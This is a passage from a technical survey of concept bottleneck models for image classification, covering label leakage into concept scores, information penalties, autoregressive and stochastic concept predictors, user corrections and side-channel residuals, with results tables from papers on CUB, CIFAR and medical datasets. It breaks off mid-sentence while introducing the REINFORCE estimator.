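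A concept that two classes share adds the same amount to both class scores, so it can't help separate them. If the table lists fur and a tail for both cats and dogs, concept scores of 0.9 and 0.8 add up to 1.7 for either species, and the model can't distinguish them. The model has no label predictor that could learn to subtract one concept score from the other.

However, the label still shapes the concepts. For each training image, Sun and colleagues mark a concept as present only if it is on the list for the image's true class. They choose two descriptions for each part based on their similarity to the image in CLIP, a network trained on captioned images. They then train the concept layer on a weighted sum of the concept loss (70%) and the label loss (30%).

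| Model | CUB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Skin lesions (HAM10000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image features, no concepts | 86.4% | 88.8% | 70.1% | 84.1% |
| LaBo, a soft model with a learned label predictor | 83.8% | 87.9% | 69.1% | 82.0% |
| Sun and colleagues | 86.0% | 89.2% | 70.1% | 83.3% |

The model almost exactly matches the accuracy of the same features without concepts, but there are good reasons to doubt that it eliminates leakage. It adds up probabilities rather than binary values, despite the paper's title. More seriously, the concept layer is trained on the class label, so a network that recognises a goldfish can raise every concept on the goldfish list. Sun and colleagues argue that the difference between two class scores depends only on the concepts that the classes don't share. This is arithmetically true, but it doesn't show that each concept's value depends only on what the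 concept names.

Their test for leakage has a similar weakness. They removed the most important concepts one after another and took a quick drop in accuracy as a sign of little leakage. On both datasets they tried, accuracy dropped fastest for their model. But it would drop even faster for a model that encoded the entire label in one neuron. Margeloiu and colleagues had found a neuron much like that in the jointly trained knee model, and this test would have rated that model as having little leakage.

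### Penalising extra information directly

The usual concept loss requires each neuron to predict its concept, but it doesn't penalise the neuron for containing anything else. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add the missing penalty. Let $z_j$ be the value that represents concept $c_j$. They want $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$ to be close to zero, so that anyone who knows the concept learns nothing more about the image from $z_j$. That quantity is hard to compute, so they minimise an upper bound on it. For each training example, their model maximises

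$$\log q(y \mid z) + \beta \sum_j \log q(c_j \mid z_j) - \gamma \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\big).$$

The first term rewards correct labels and the second rewards correct concepts, as in ordinary joint training. The third uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ to compare two distributions. The network produces $p(z_j \mid x)$ from the image, as a number with random noise added. The target $q(z_j \mid c_j)$ depends only on the true concept and is centred on 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Because both distributions have the same amount of noise, the divergence reduces to half the squared distance between their centres.

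The penalty pulls the scores of all images with a concept towards the same value, and the noise obscures the small differences that remain. Scores of 2.9 for dogs and 3.1 for cats would do little to tell them apart when the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Corrections are also simpler, since a user can set $z_j$ to 3 or −3 instead of using Koh and colleagues' percentile rule.

To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some known attributes from the concept set. They then estimated the share of uncertainty about each withheld attribute that the concept values removed, beyond what the true concepts already revealed. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain synthetic images of objects, and AwA2 contains photographs of animals. Each cell below gives this leakage measure, then label accuracy, both in per cent.

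| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 28.1 / 99.9 | 18.1 / 100.0 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 | 1.4 / 91.1 |
| Low penalty | 10.7 / 92.7 | 2.5 / 100.0 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 | 1.0 / 90.6 |
| Medium penalty | 6.7 / 46.0 | 0.2 / 32.2 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 2.8 / 77.4 | 0.9 / 90.1 |
| High penalty | 0.0 / 24.9 | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 | 0.7 / 88.7 |

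On the synthetic images, the high penalty removes all measured leakage and accuracy falls sharply, as expected when the label depends on the withheld attributes. Two models that binarise their concepts reached about 24% and 30% accuracy on the same tasks, so the penalty gives roughly the same accuracy as binarisation. Average concept accuracy on CUB fell only slightly under the penalty, from 96.3% to 95.8%.

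The low-penalty result on Shapes3D suggests that the measure can miss leakage. Measured leakage falls to 2.5%, yet the model still identifies every shape, even though the concepts alone support only about 30% accuracy. The measure tests separately for the withheld floor and wall colours, so a model can score low on both and still encode the object's shape, which is the label.

The penalty reduces leakage much less on photographs. Leakage on CIFAR-10 barely changes, and on CUB the fall from 3.8 to 2.4 is not much larger than the variation between runs. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that the capacity of the image network limits the penalty's effect. The concept accuracies fit that explanation, since all of the models predict the synthetic concepts perfectly but only about 85% of the concepts on CIFAR-10. When a network can't tell whether a concept is present, it can't match the right target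 either, and the size of its error will depend on the image.

Almudévar and colleagues also object that binarisation removes leakage only from the label predictor's input and leaves the neurons whose outputs are binarised as leaky as before. They are right, which matters to anyone who wants to interpret or reuse those neurons. It matters less to a user who only reads and corrects the binary values, because the label depends only on those values.

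### The accuracy gap in current models

Recent concept models usually start from a large pretrained image network and train two small stages on top of it, one after the other. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that training the stages separately does not prevent leakage if both are linear. Multiplying the image features by one matrix to get concepts, and the concepts by another to get labels, is the same as multiplying the features by a single matrix. With enough concepts, the model can therefore match any linear classifier on the original features, whatever the concepts are. Such models reached over 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a set of 100 image classes, with random strings of letters as their concepts.

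Tapli and colleagues make the concept predictor non-linear, which prevents the two matrices from merging. Accuracy with random strings as concepts is then roughly 25 points lower than the 82.3% achieved with relevant concepts. This is an improvement, but the random strings still give well over 50% accuracy on a task where guessing would give 1%. The concept values are still soft, and the label predictor still trains on them.

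The paper also measures how much accuracy a concept layer loses, but it compares concept models only with a linear classifier on the same image features, not hard concepts with soft ones. On ImageNet100, the non-linear concept model reached 82.3% accuracy and the linear classifier 91.3%. On Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, the figures were 33.6% and 47.3%. Training the label predictor to imitate the linear classifier raised the concept model's accuracy to 85.5% on ImageNet100 and 35.4% on Places365. Tapli and colleagues caution that these improved models still need to be checked for leakage.

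## Predicting concepts one after another, and jointly

A hard model can lose accuracy even when its concept set is complete, because it usually predicts each concept separately. Suppose every animal in a dataset has either fur or scales, and a photograph is too blurry to show which. A sensible concept predictor gives each concept a probability of 0.5. If the model samples the two values independently, a quarter of its samples have both fur and scales, and another quarter have neither. The label predictor was trained on true concepts, which never include these combinations, so its output for that half of the samples is more or less arbitrary.

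Havasi and colleagues attribute part of the accuracy gap between hard and soft models to this. A soft model passes the pair (0.5, 0.5) to its label predictor, which can learn during training what that pair usually means. A hard model's label predictor cannot learn this. If this explanation is right, some of the accuracy that soft models gain through leakage makes up for a crude concept predictor, and a hard model with a better concept predictor could gain the same accuracy without leakage.

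The problem grows quickly with the number of concepts. If a photograph could equally well show either of two bird species that differ in 20 concepts, sampling each of those concepts independently produces the correct list for one species or the other about once in 524,000 attempts. All the other samples mix concepts from both species.

### A chain of predictions

Havasi and colleagues' remedy is to predict the concepts in a fixed order and to let each prediction depend on the ones before it. An ordinary concept predictor treats the probability of a whole set of concept values as the product of $p(c_k \mid x)$ over all concepts. The new one uses

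$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1}).$$

This is the chain rule of probability, which holds exactly for any set of concepts in any order. Statisticians call a model of this form autoregressive. Research on multi-label classification, where one input can have several labels, had already used the same idea under the name "classifier chains".

In the bird model, a large image network processes the photograph once. Each of the 112 concepts has its own network with 50 hidden units, which takes the image network's output and the values of all earlier concepts as input. During training, the earlier values come from the annotations. At prediction time, the model has to supply them itself, so it samples $c_1$, feeds the result into the network for $c_2$, samples $c_2$, and so on through the last concept. It repeats this sampling 200 times and averages the label predictions,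 as the plain hard model does. The label predictor still trains separately on true concepts.

For the blurred animal, the first draw gives "fur" half the time. The network for scales can then use that result to output a probability near 0 after "fur" and near 1 after "no fur". Every sample describes a possible animal, and furry and scaly animals appear equally often.

### Corrections that reach earlier concepts

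In an ordinary model, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged, but an autoregressive model can use the correction as evidence about the rest. Updating later concepts is easy because their networks receive the corrected value as input. Updating earlier concepts is harder because the model has already sampled them by the time it reaches the correction.

Havasi and colleagues solve this with importance sampling, which draws samples from a convenient distribution and then weights them to match the desired one:

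1. The model goes through the concepts in order. It draws each uncorrected concept as usual and sets each corrected one to the user's value.
2. It gives the sample a weight, which is the product of the probabilities it would have assigned to the user's values: $w = \prod_{k \in I} p(\hat{c}_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1})$, where $I$ is the set of corrected concepts and $\hat{c}_k$ is the corrected value.
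3. It takes the weighted average of the label predictions, dividing by the sum of the weights.

Let $c_1$ be fur and $c_2$ be scales, with $p(c_1 = 1) = 0.5$. Suppose that the model gives scales a probability of 0.01 if the animal has fur and 0.8 if it doesn't. A user looks at the animal and sets scales to 1. Of 200 samples, about 100 have fur, and each gets a weight of 0.01. The other 100 get a weight of 0.8. The probability of fur is now

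$$p(c_1 = 1 \mid c_2 = 1) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.01}{0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 0.012.$$

One correction lowers the probability of fur from 50% to about 1%. An ordinary hard model would leave it at 50%, so half its samples would combine fur with the scales the user had just confirmed.

The method is less reliable when the model assigns a correction low probability. If only two or three of the 200 samples contain earlier values that fit the correction, those few carry nearly all the weight, and the estimate becomes noisy. Several unlikely corrections make this worse, because their probabilities multiply.

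Researchers call such corrections interventions, but the calculation treats them as observations. In causal inference, intervening on a variable means forcing it to a value, which gives no information about its causes. Here the user reports a fact about the animal, so it makes sense to revise all related predictions. Havasi and colleagues say that their model does not capture causal relationships. Some later designs do arrange the concepts and the label in a causal graph, as *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) describes.

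### Accuracy, corrections and cost

The table compares the autoregressive model with the plain hard model and with the highest soft-model score in each column.

| Model | MIMIC-III, all concepts right | MIMIC-III, label accuracy | CUB, all concepts right | CUB, label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best soft result | 38.7% | 48.0% | 48.1% | 82.7% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

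On the hospital records, the autoregressive model has the highest label accuracy, so matching the soft models there does not require leakage. On the birds, it comes within a point of the best soft model and predicts every concept correctly far more often. It also responds best to corrections on both datasets, while the sequential and joint soft models get worse. Its advantage over the plain hard model has to come from partial corrections, because once a user has corrected every concept, both models rely only on a label predictor trained on the same true concepts.

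The autoregressive model differs from the plain one in more than its chain. On CUB it trained for 200 epochs instead of 150, and on both datasets its small networks give it extra capacity. The hospital comparison is again fairer, since both models trained for 20 epochs. The hospital data also suit a chain, because some of the concepts, such as mild and severe fever, can't both be true.

Training with the chain takes much longer. An epoch on CUB took 83.2 seconds, compared with 52.7 for the soft models, which needed only 60 epochs, so total training time was about 4.6 hours against 53 minutes. An epoch on MIMIC-III took 173.4 seconds against 24.2, because the rest of that model is so small that the chain accounts for most of the computation. Havasi and colleagues describe these times as approximate.

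The jump from 68.0% to 81.4% on CUB does not mean the model got many more individual concepts right. *A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (2020) explains that capturing the dependence between labels is crucial for getting every label right at once, but in theory unnecessary for average accuracy per label. The two goals can conflict. Suppose a dataset also includes birds, and a blurred animal has a 40% chance of having only fur, a 30% chance of having only scales and a 30% chance of having neither. Fur and scales are each more likely absent than present, so separate predictions give "neither", which is right 30% of the time. The best joint guess is "only fur", which is right 40% of the time. But "neither" gets 65% of the individual concepts right on average, compared with 55% for "only fur".

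### What the bird result measures

All-concepts accuracy on CUB requires getting all 112 concepts right, which is almost the same task as naming the species. Havasi and colleagues kept Koh and colleagues' majority vote, so all photographs of a species share one list of concept values. There are therefore at most 200 valid lists, and a linear classifier can identify the species from the true list without error.

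The autoregressive model's scores fit this description. It gets all concepts right for 81.4% of photographs and the species right for 81.7%, so it very rarely predicts the species correctly while missing a concept. The plain hard model's figures are 68.0% and 79.5%. The early values in the autoregressive chain probably point to a single species, so they can determine the later values without the image. This is an inference from the scores and from how the data were built, since Havasi and colleagues did not test for it.

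Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a model which identifies the species can reach 100% concept accuracy by looking up that species' list of concept values, without checking the photograph for any of them. They compared these species-level values with the original annotations, in which one crowdworker described each photograph, and the two agreed on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. When they kept only the annotations that the worker had marked as definite, agreement was still only about 84%.

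Some of the disagreement arises because a pose or a branch hides part of the bird, and some because males and females of a species look different and the majority vote records only the more common plumage. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a concept predictor that relied only on what each photograph shows would score about 82% against the species-level values, and that anything well above that score must come from recognising the species. Current models score about 95%. The conclusion is probably a little too strong, because single annotators make mistakes that a good predictor could avoid. But reading the photograph more accurately than an annotator can't explain correct predictions about a tail that is outside the picture.

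Researchers who show these concepts to people have had to work around the problem. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) asked participants to tell two species of sparrow apart, and kept only photographs in which all the relevant body parts were clearly visible. Otherwise, participants would have seen concept predictions they could not check.

Saralajew and colleagues also measured how well the concept values predict the species. They trained a network only on the species-level concepts, without the label, and then fitted a linear classifier to its concept scores. The classifier identified the species correctly in 72.1% of photographs, and in 72.6% when they first converted the scores to binary values. The best classifier trained on the true annotations of individual photographs reached only 37.5%. They don't treat 37.5% as a strict ceiling, since the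 annotations are noisy and an image may show degrees of a property that a yes-or-no answer omits. Even so, neither binary values nor a concept predictor trained without the label kept species information out of these concepts.

Whether this is leakage depends on which annotations count as the truth. The species-level concepts already determine the species, so a measure that counts only label information beyond what they contain will never detect leakage in the full set of CUB concepts. There could be a lot of leakage relative to what is visible in each photograph.

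Another of their experiments shows that the species information often comes from the bird's head, which a model trained on species-level concepts used to predict what the body looked like. The model scored each concept from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, and they checked whether the highest-scoring patch lay near the right body part. It did for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. Training on the annotations of individual photographs changed these figures to 59% and 46%. The chain in an autoregressive model can also infer a body part from the rest of the bird, and training on species-level concepts rewards it for doing so.

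For these reasons, the hospital results are better evidence that modelling dependence helps, although the gains there are only about two percentage points. The CUB results probably also overstate how well the chain responds to corrections. A few corrections narrow down the species, and the remaining labels can then be filled in correctly because they come from that species' list. They would be harder to fill in for an unusual bird annotated as it actually looks.

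### One distribution for all the concepts

Sampling a chain is slow because each concept has to wait for the one before it. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, predict all the concepts at once, together with how they vary together. Their network outputs a mean score $\mu_i$ for each concept and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which define a multivariate normal distribution over the raw scores:

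$$\eta \mid x \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu(x), \Sigma(x)).$$

To make a prediction, the model draws scores $\eta$ for all concepts together, converts each to a probability with a sigmoid, and draws a binary value from that probability. Because the scores are drawn together, the concepts can depend on each other. If the scores for fur and scales have a negative covariance, a draw that raises one tends to lower the other. The label predictor receives only the binary values, and the model averages the predictor's output over 100 draws.

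The covariance matrix can vary by image or stay fixed for the whole dataset. A fixed matrix lets people inspect which concepts are correlated across the dataset, while an image-specific one is more flexible and was generally more accurate. In the image-specific version, a penalty on the off-diagonal entries of the inverse matrix discourages unnecessary links between concepts.

Corrections need no weighted samples, because a normal distribution has an exact formula for updating some variables once others are known. If a user corrects concept $i$ and its score moves from $\mu_i$ to $\eta_i'$, the mean of every other score becomes

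$$\bar{\mu}_j = \mu_j + \frac{\Sigma_{ji}}{\Sigma_{ii}}\,(\eta_i' - \mu_i).$$

The order of the concepts does not matter, but the method still needs a rule for how far a correction should move the score. Koh and colleagues' percentile rule can move it in the wrong direction. Suppose that the mean score for yellow wings is 4, the 95th percentile of the training scores is 3, and a user confirms that the wings are yellow. The rule lowers the score by 1, and the model reduces the probability of every concept that usually accompanies yellow wings.

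Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead require the corrected concept's score to move in the direction of the correction. They choose the score that makes the corrected value most probable while staying inside a 99% confidence region around the original prediction. For a single concept, this moves the score by about 2.58 standard deviations. For example, if the scores for fur and scales both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, with a covariance of −3.6, setting scales to 1 moves its score to about 5.15. The mean score for fur falls to −0.9 × 5.15, or about −4.6, and the probability of fur drops from 50% to about 1%, much as in the autoregressive example.

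This approach has limits that a chain doesn't share. A normal distribution describes only linear relations between pairs of scores, so it can't directly represent a rule such as "exactly one of these three". The matrix also grows with the square of the number of concepts, from 6,328 distinct entries for 112 concepts to almost 400,000 for 892.

The models also differ in training. Because sampling is fast, Vandenhirtz and colleagues train both predictors jointly, using an approximation that lets the label loss pass back through the binary values. The model therefore lacks the protection of independent training, and the joint loss could lead even binary concepts to encode the label. There is no obvious sign of this at the weight used here, since the concepts are at least as accurate as the autoregressive model's on two of three datasets and nearly as accurate on the third.

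The next table gives average accuracy per concept, then label accuracy. The CIFAR-10 concepts come from CLIP, and the synthetic data have a fixed covariance between concepts.

| Model | Synthetic | CUB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, joint | 61.4% / 58.4% | 95.0% / 67.7% | 85.5% / 69.7% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 62.2% / 59.6% | 95.3% / 69.2% | 85.3% / 68.9% |
| Stochastic, fixed covariance | 61.6% / 58.4% | 95.0% / 68.2% | 85.9% / 70.7% |
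| Stochastic, image-specific covariance | 62.4% / 59.0% | 95.2% / 69.9% | 86.0% / 71.7% |

Before any corrections, the differences are small. The stochastic model's lead over the autoregressive model on CUB is about the size of the variation between runs. The CUB scores are lower than those of Havasi and colleagues because this comparison uses a smaller image network and a linear label predictor. The autoregressive model's advantage on CUB is only 0.4 percentage points when measured per concept.

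The models differ more clearly when concepts are corrected. Vandenhirtz and colleagues corrected the most uncertain concept first, the one whose predicted probability was closest to 0.5. The stochastic model's accuracy rose fastest over the first few corrections, which a real user is most likely to make. The autoregressive model matched or overtook it only when nearly all the concepts had been set to their true values. Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute that late advantage to independent training, and point out that the stochastic model could also be trained this way.

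Independent training had its own drawback on CIFAR-100, where 892 concepts came from CLIP. The autoregressive model's accuracy initially fell as concepts were corrected. Vandenhirtz and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the label predictor, which had trained on noisy "true" concepts, and the concept predictor, which supplied the uncorrected concepts in its input.

All the models took about equally long to train per epoch, but the autoregressive model took 15 times as long to make predictions as any of the others, including the stochastic model. In Havasi and colleagues' timings, the autoregressive model was also slower to train, so training time probably depends on the implementation.

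### Adding dependence to a finished model

None of these comparisons isolates the value of modelling dependence, because the models also differ in how they were trained. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*. They froze a trained hard model and added a small module that predicts the covariance. They trained only this module, so any change in accuracy must come from it.

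On CUB, label accuracy rose from 67.4% to 68.4%, while concept accuracy stayed at 94.9%. Label accuracy averaged over the whole course of correction, from no concepts corrected to all of them, rose from 95.5% to 96.8%. Training the module took 12 minutes, compared with two hours for the original model. A stochastic model trained from scratch with a fixed covariance did worse than the plain model before corrections, at 65.5%, but better under correction.

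So the dependence itself added about one point without corrections and somewhat more with them. These figures come from one dataset, the one whose concepts are easiest to infer from each other. Switching the module off restores the original model's predictions exactly, which Hoffmann and colleagues suggest could matter in medicine, where a regulator may already have approved the original.

Spreading a correction to other concepts can also introduce errors. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) corrected concepts in random order on AwA2, a set of animal photographs. The stochastic model's concept predictions got slightly worse over the first corrections before improving. A user who fixes one concept may therefore have to check others that were right before.

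### Missing concepts

Modelling dependence between concepts improves a model's estimate of which combination of named concepts is present, but it can't add a property that none of the concepts describes. In the cats and dogs example, the label predictor couldn't tell the two animals apart even with a perfect joint distribution over fur and tail.

Marcou and colleagues, who extend the stochastic model with a side channel, also tested the original model with fewer concepts, cutting CUB from 112 to 22 and AwA2 from 85 to 9.

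| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Linear classifier on true concepts | 100.0% | 84.9% | 100.0% | 76.2% |

Both concept models perform about as well as the ordinary network when given the full concept sets, but much worse than it when given the reduced sets. Modelling dependence between the concepts then recovers only 1.1 points on the birds and 0.2 on the other animals.

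The bottom row suggests that the models fail on the two datasets for different reasons. Given the true values of the 22 bird concepts, the label predictor identifies the species 84.9% of the time, much more often than the ordinary network does, so most of the bird models' errors come from predicting those concepts from the photograph. The 90 missing concepts would have helped partly by reducing the effect of such errors on the predicted label. The nine animal concepts, by contrast, allow only 76.2% accuracy even when all of them are correct. The ordinary network reaches 92.5%, so the photographs contain much more information about the label. A linear label predictor can't get that information from the nine true values, however well the model captures the relations between them.

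## Side channels for information the concepts lack

No restriction on the concepts can supply what a concept set leaves out. Rounding, independent training and joint concept prediction change how well the predicted concepts match the true ones, or how the label predictor uses them, but not what the true values contain. The chain rule for mutual information shows how much is missing:

$$I(Y; C, X) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; X \mid C).$$

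The left side is all the information the concepts and the image together give about the label, and the last term is the part that an incomplete concept set lacks. A leaky model encodes some of that missing information in the concept scores.

A side channel, also called a residual or a bypass, carries information the concepts lack. It is a set of unnamed variables $z$ that the model computes from the image and passes to the label predictor alongside the concepts. In the cats and dogs example, one extra bit that is 1 for cats and 0 for dogs would raise accuracy from 50% to 100%. The fur and tail values could both stay at 1, so correcting them would not erase the information that distinguishes cats from dogs.

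Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, show that many such designs fit one formula:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c,z} p(c \mid x)\, p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid c, z).$$

The designs differ in what $z$ consists of and in how they train the three parts. Training matters because the formula does not limit $z$ to information the concepts lack, so $z$ could contain the whole label.

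### Extra units beside the named ones

The simplest side channel is a few extra neurons in the bottleneck with no concept loss. The missing concepts have no annotations, so only the label loss can train these neurons, which is why Mahinpei and colleagues trained their version jointly. In their task with three numbers, the bottleneck had named neurons for the signs of $x$ and $y$, and an unnamed one meant for the sign of $z$.

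The label loss falls whichever neuron carries information about the missing sign. Adding the extra neuron therefore does little to stop the named ones from leaking, and they still predicted concepts other than their own with AUCs above 0.6.

The unnamed neuron's AUC of 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 across runs, may understate how well it learned the missing concept. A neuron with an AUC of 0 ranks the cases in exactly the reverse order, which is as informative as the right order because the label predictor can give the neuron a negative weight. Nothing in training fixes the sign of an unnamed neuron. If the spread is a standard deviation, most runs must have been far from 0.5, so the neuron probably learned the concept in many of them, with an unpredictable sign. The design would still have failed at its purpose, which was to keep leaked information out of the named concepts.

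Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, gave the unnamed units more guidance. Their joint loss adds two terms to the usual label and concept losses, both adapted from self-explaining neural networks, a design that learns concepts without annotations:

- A small extra network has to tell whether a set of concept values and a set of image features come from the same photograph. This rewards the units for retaining information about the image.
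- A stability term requires the prediction to respond to small changes in the image features as if the weight on each concept were constant.

For each photograph, the model also keeps only the most active half of the unnamed units and sets the others to zero.

On CUB, adding 144 unnamed units to the 112 named concepts reduced the species error from 19.9% to 17.7%, close to the 17.5% that Koh and colleagues reported for a network without concepts. Concept predictions also became slightly more accurate. With 16 unnamed units, the error was 18.3%, which is within the variation between runs.

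These gains more likely come from the label predictor than from missing concepts, because the 112 concepts already determine the species. An ordinary bottleneck model has fixed weights from concepts to labels, whereas this one has a separate network that computes new weights for every photograph. If that network detects a gull, it can produce weights that favour "gull" almost regardless of the concept values. Debot and Marra therefore count the weights as part of the side channel, which means that, on their view, the model would have one even without any unnamed units.

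### A residual fitted after the concepts

One way to stop a side channel from disturbing the concepts is to add it last. The post-hoc hybrid that Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) introduced in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* starts from an image network that someone has already trained:

1. The network converts each image into a vector of features, $h(x)$.
2. Each concept gets a direction in the feature space. This is either the direction that best separates example images with the concept from images without it, or CLIP's representation of the concept's name. An image's score for the concept is its position along that direction.
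3. A sparse linear label predictor $g$ learns to predict the label from the concept scores $s(x)$. It then stays fixed.
4. A second linear predictor $r$, the residual, learns directly from the features. It minimises $L_Y\big(g(s(x)) + r(h(x)),\, y\big)$, so it has to make up for whatever the concept-based prediction got wrong.

Fitting the residual can't alter the concept scores or their weights, and a user who removes it gets back exactly the model from step 3.

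The table gives accuracy for CUB and the two CIFAR datasets of everyday images. It gives mean average precision for COCO-Stuff, which contains scenes with several objects. This metric measures how well a model ranks images that contain an object above images that don't. The table gives AUC for HAM10000 and ISIC, which contain images of skin lesions.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | COCO-Stuff | CUB | HAM10000 | ISIC |
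|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 77.7% | 52.0% | 0.741 | 58.8% | 0.947 | 0.736 |
| Concepts and residual | 87.1% | 68.0% | 0.768 | 61.0% | 0.962 | 0.801 |
| Original network | 88.8% | 70.1% | 0.770 | 61.2% | 0.963 | 0.821 |

The residual added 16 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100, where the model had only 170 general visual concepts for 100 classes. A larger set of 527 concepts, chosen for those classes and represented by CLIP, raised the concept-only accuracy to 60.0% and the hybrid's to 69.1%, which reduced the residual's contribution to 9.1 points.

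The hybrid's close match to the original network is weak evidence that its concepts are useful. On several of these datasets, the original model was a linear classifier on the same features, and the concept part of the hybrid is also linear. The residual can therefore always supply the difference between the two, so a hybrid built on useless concepts could reach the same accuracy.

The gap between the first two rows is also an inexact measure of what the concepts lack. Because $g$ trains on soft concept scores, the concept-only model may already leak. The residual may also be compensating for badly predicted concepts, not just missing ones.

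Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that the residual mostly changes predictions that the concept part got wrong, and doesn't change confident ones. They concede that the residual could dominate when the concepts are too weak for the task.

They also tested whether people could still repair such a model by editing its concept weights, which changes its behaviour on all images instead of one. In each of ten scenarios, a training class contained a misleading cue. In one, every training photograph of a table also showed a dog, but no test photograph of a table did. Setting the misleading concept's weight for the affected class to zero, and scaling up the other weights to compensate, raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 75.0% in the concept-only model and from 65.7% to 71.3% in the hybrid. The hybrid's residual reads the image features directly, so it can still associate dogs with tables after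 the edit.

In a user study, by contrast, the residual barely reduced the benefit of editing. Thirty machine learning practitioners and researchers removed concepts that seemed irrelevant from the ten with the largest weights for a class. Accuracy on the affected classes rose by 9.9 points without the residual and by 9.4 points with it. The two experiments used different image networks and concepts, so it is unclear how much a residual usually interferes with editing.

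### Giving the residual names

A residual that improves accuracy shows that the concepts are missing information, but not which information. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tries to replace the residual with named concepts, one direction at a time.

Their model starts with a base set of concepts, each represented by CLIP's embedding of its name, and a few extra directions with random starting values. Each training batch gets two passes. The first updates the label weights of the named concepts, using only those concepts to make the prediction. The second holds these weights fixed and trains the extra directions to reduce the remaining error, as the residual does in the post-hoc hybrid.

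The model then replaces one extra direction with a new vector that starts near the average of the existing concept embeddings. Training moves this vector to improve label accuracy and to bring it closer to the five most similar entries in a large bank of candidate nouns and adjectives. The vector gets its name from the bank, and the process repeats until no unnamed directions are left. For example, the new concept "nectar" helped separate honeybees from dragonflies, and "rough" helped separate hawthorn fruit from peaches.

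The next table shows accuracy before and after this process on five collections from LAD, a dataset with annotated attributes, and on CUB. The third row gives the accuracy of an independently trained bottleneck model that uses the human annotations.

| Model | Animals | Electronics | Fruit | Hairstyles | Vehicles | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base concepts | 79.0% | 77.1% | 43.6% | 14.3% | 75.5% | 59.9% |
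| With discovered concepts | 89.8% | 80.5% | 66.2% | 38.6% | 83.0% | 62.4% |
| Annotated concepts | 89.6% | 78.3% | 55.4% | 33.9% | 79.1% | 65.1% |
| Image features, no concepts | 94.3% | 86.6% | 73.9% | 49.2% | 86.7% | 72.1% |

The discovered concepts raise accuracy by 3 to 24 points and beat the annotated ones on every dataset except CUB. Shang and colleagues suspect that everyday words don't capture the subtle differences between bird species, and suggest a specialised bank of candidate concepts for such tasks. On CIFAR-10, the model reached 88.0% with ten discovered concepts, compared with 88.6% for a linear classifier on the image features. On CIFAR-100, it reached 67.9% with fifteen, compared with 70.0% for the linear classifier.

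It is doubtful how much of this improvement the new names explain. Training pulls each new vector toward a dictionary word but also adjusts it to reduce the label loss, and the method never replaces the finished vector with the word's exact embedding. The vector named "nectar" may therefore partly detect honeybees. If so, the method moves information from an openly unnamed channel into a leaky concept. The comparison with annotated concepts has a related problem, because that model's label predictor was trained on true concept values, while Shang and colleagues trained theirs on soft scores.

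The CIFAR-10 result also needs a caveat, because a linear classifier with ten classes uses at most ten directions in the feature space. Ten free vectors are therefore enough to reproduce the classifier, however poor the original concepts are. Pulling the vectors towards real words only partly limits this freedom.

### Binary latent concepts

Havasi and colleagues built a side channel for their hard model, in which both the concepts and the unnamed variables are binary. Their concept predictor outputs probabilities for the named concepts $c$ and for a set of latent concepts $z$, and the label predictor receives sampled values of both. Training maximises the average, over the training data, of

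$$\log p_\theta(c \mid x) + \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta(z \mid x)}\big[p_\phi(y \mid c, z)\big],$$

where $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the parameters of the concept predictor and the label predictor. The left-hand term rewards accurate concepts, as usual. The other term rewards a high probability for the correct label, averaged over the possible latent values.

The $c$ in that label term is the true concept vector, so the label predictor doesn't receive the predicted concepts during training. Encoding the label in the named concepts therefore doesn't reduce the label loss, and the image can help predict the label only through $z$. This is the main difference from the extra neuron that Mahinpei and colleagues tried. In their model, the label loss could also reach the named neurons, so label information didn't have to go through the extra one.

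Binary samples create a difficulty for training, because a small change in a probability usually leaves the sampled value as it was, so there is no slope for gradient descent to follow. Havasi and colleagues use an estimator known as REINFORCE, which rests on the identity

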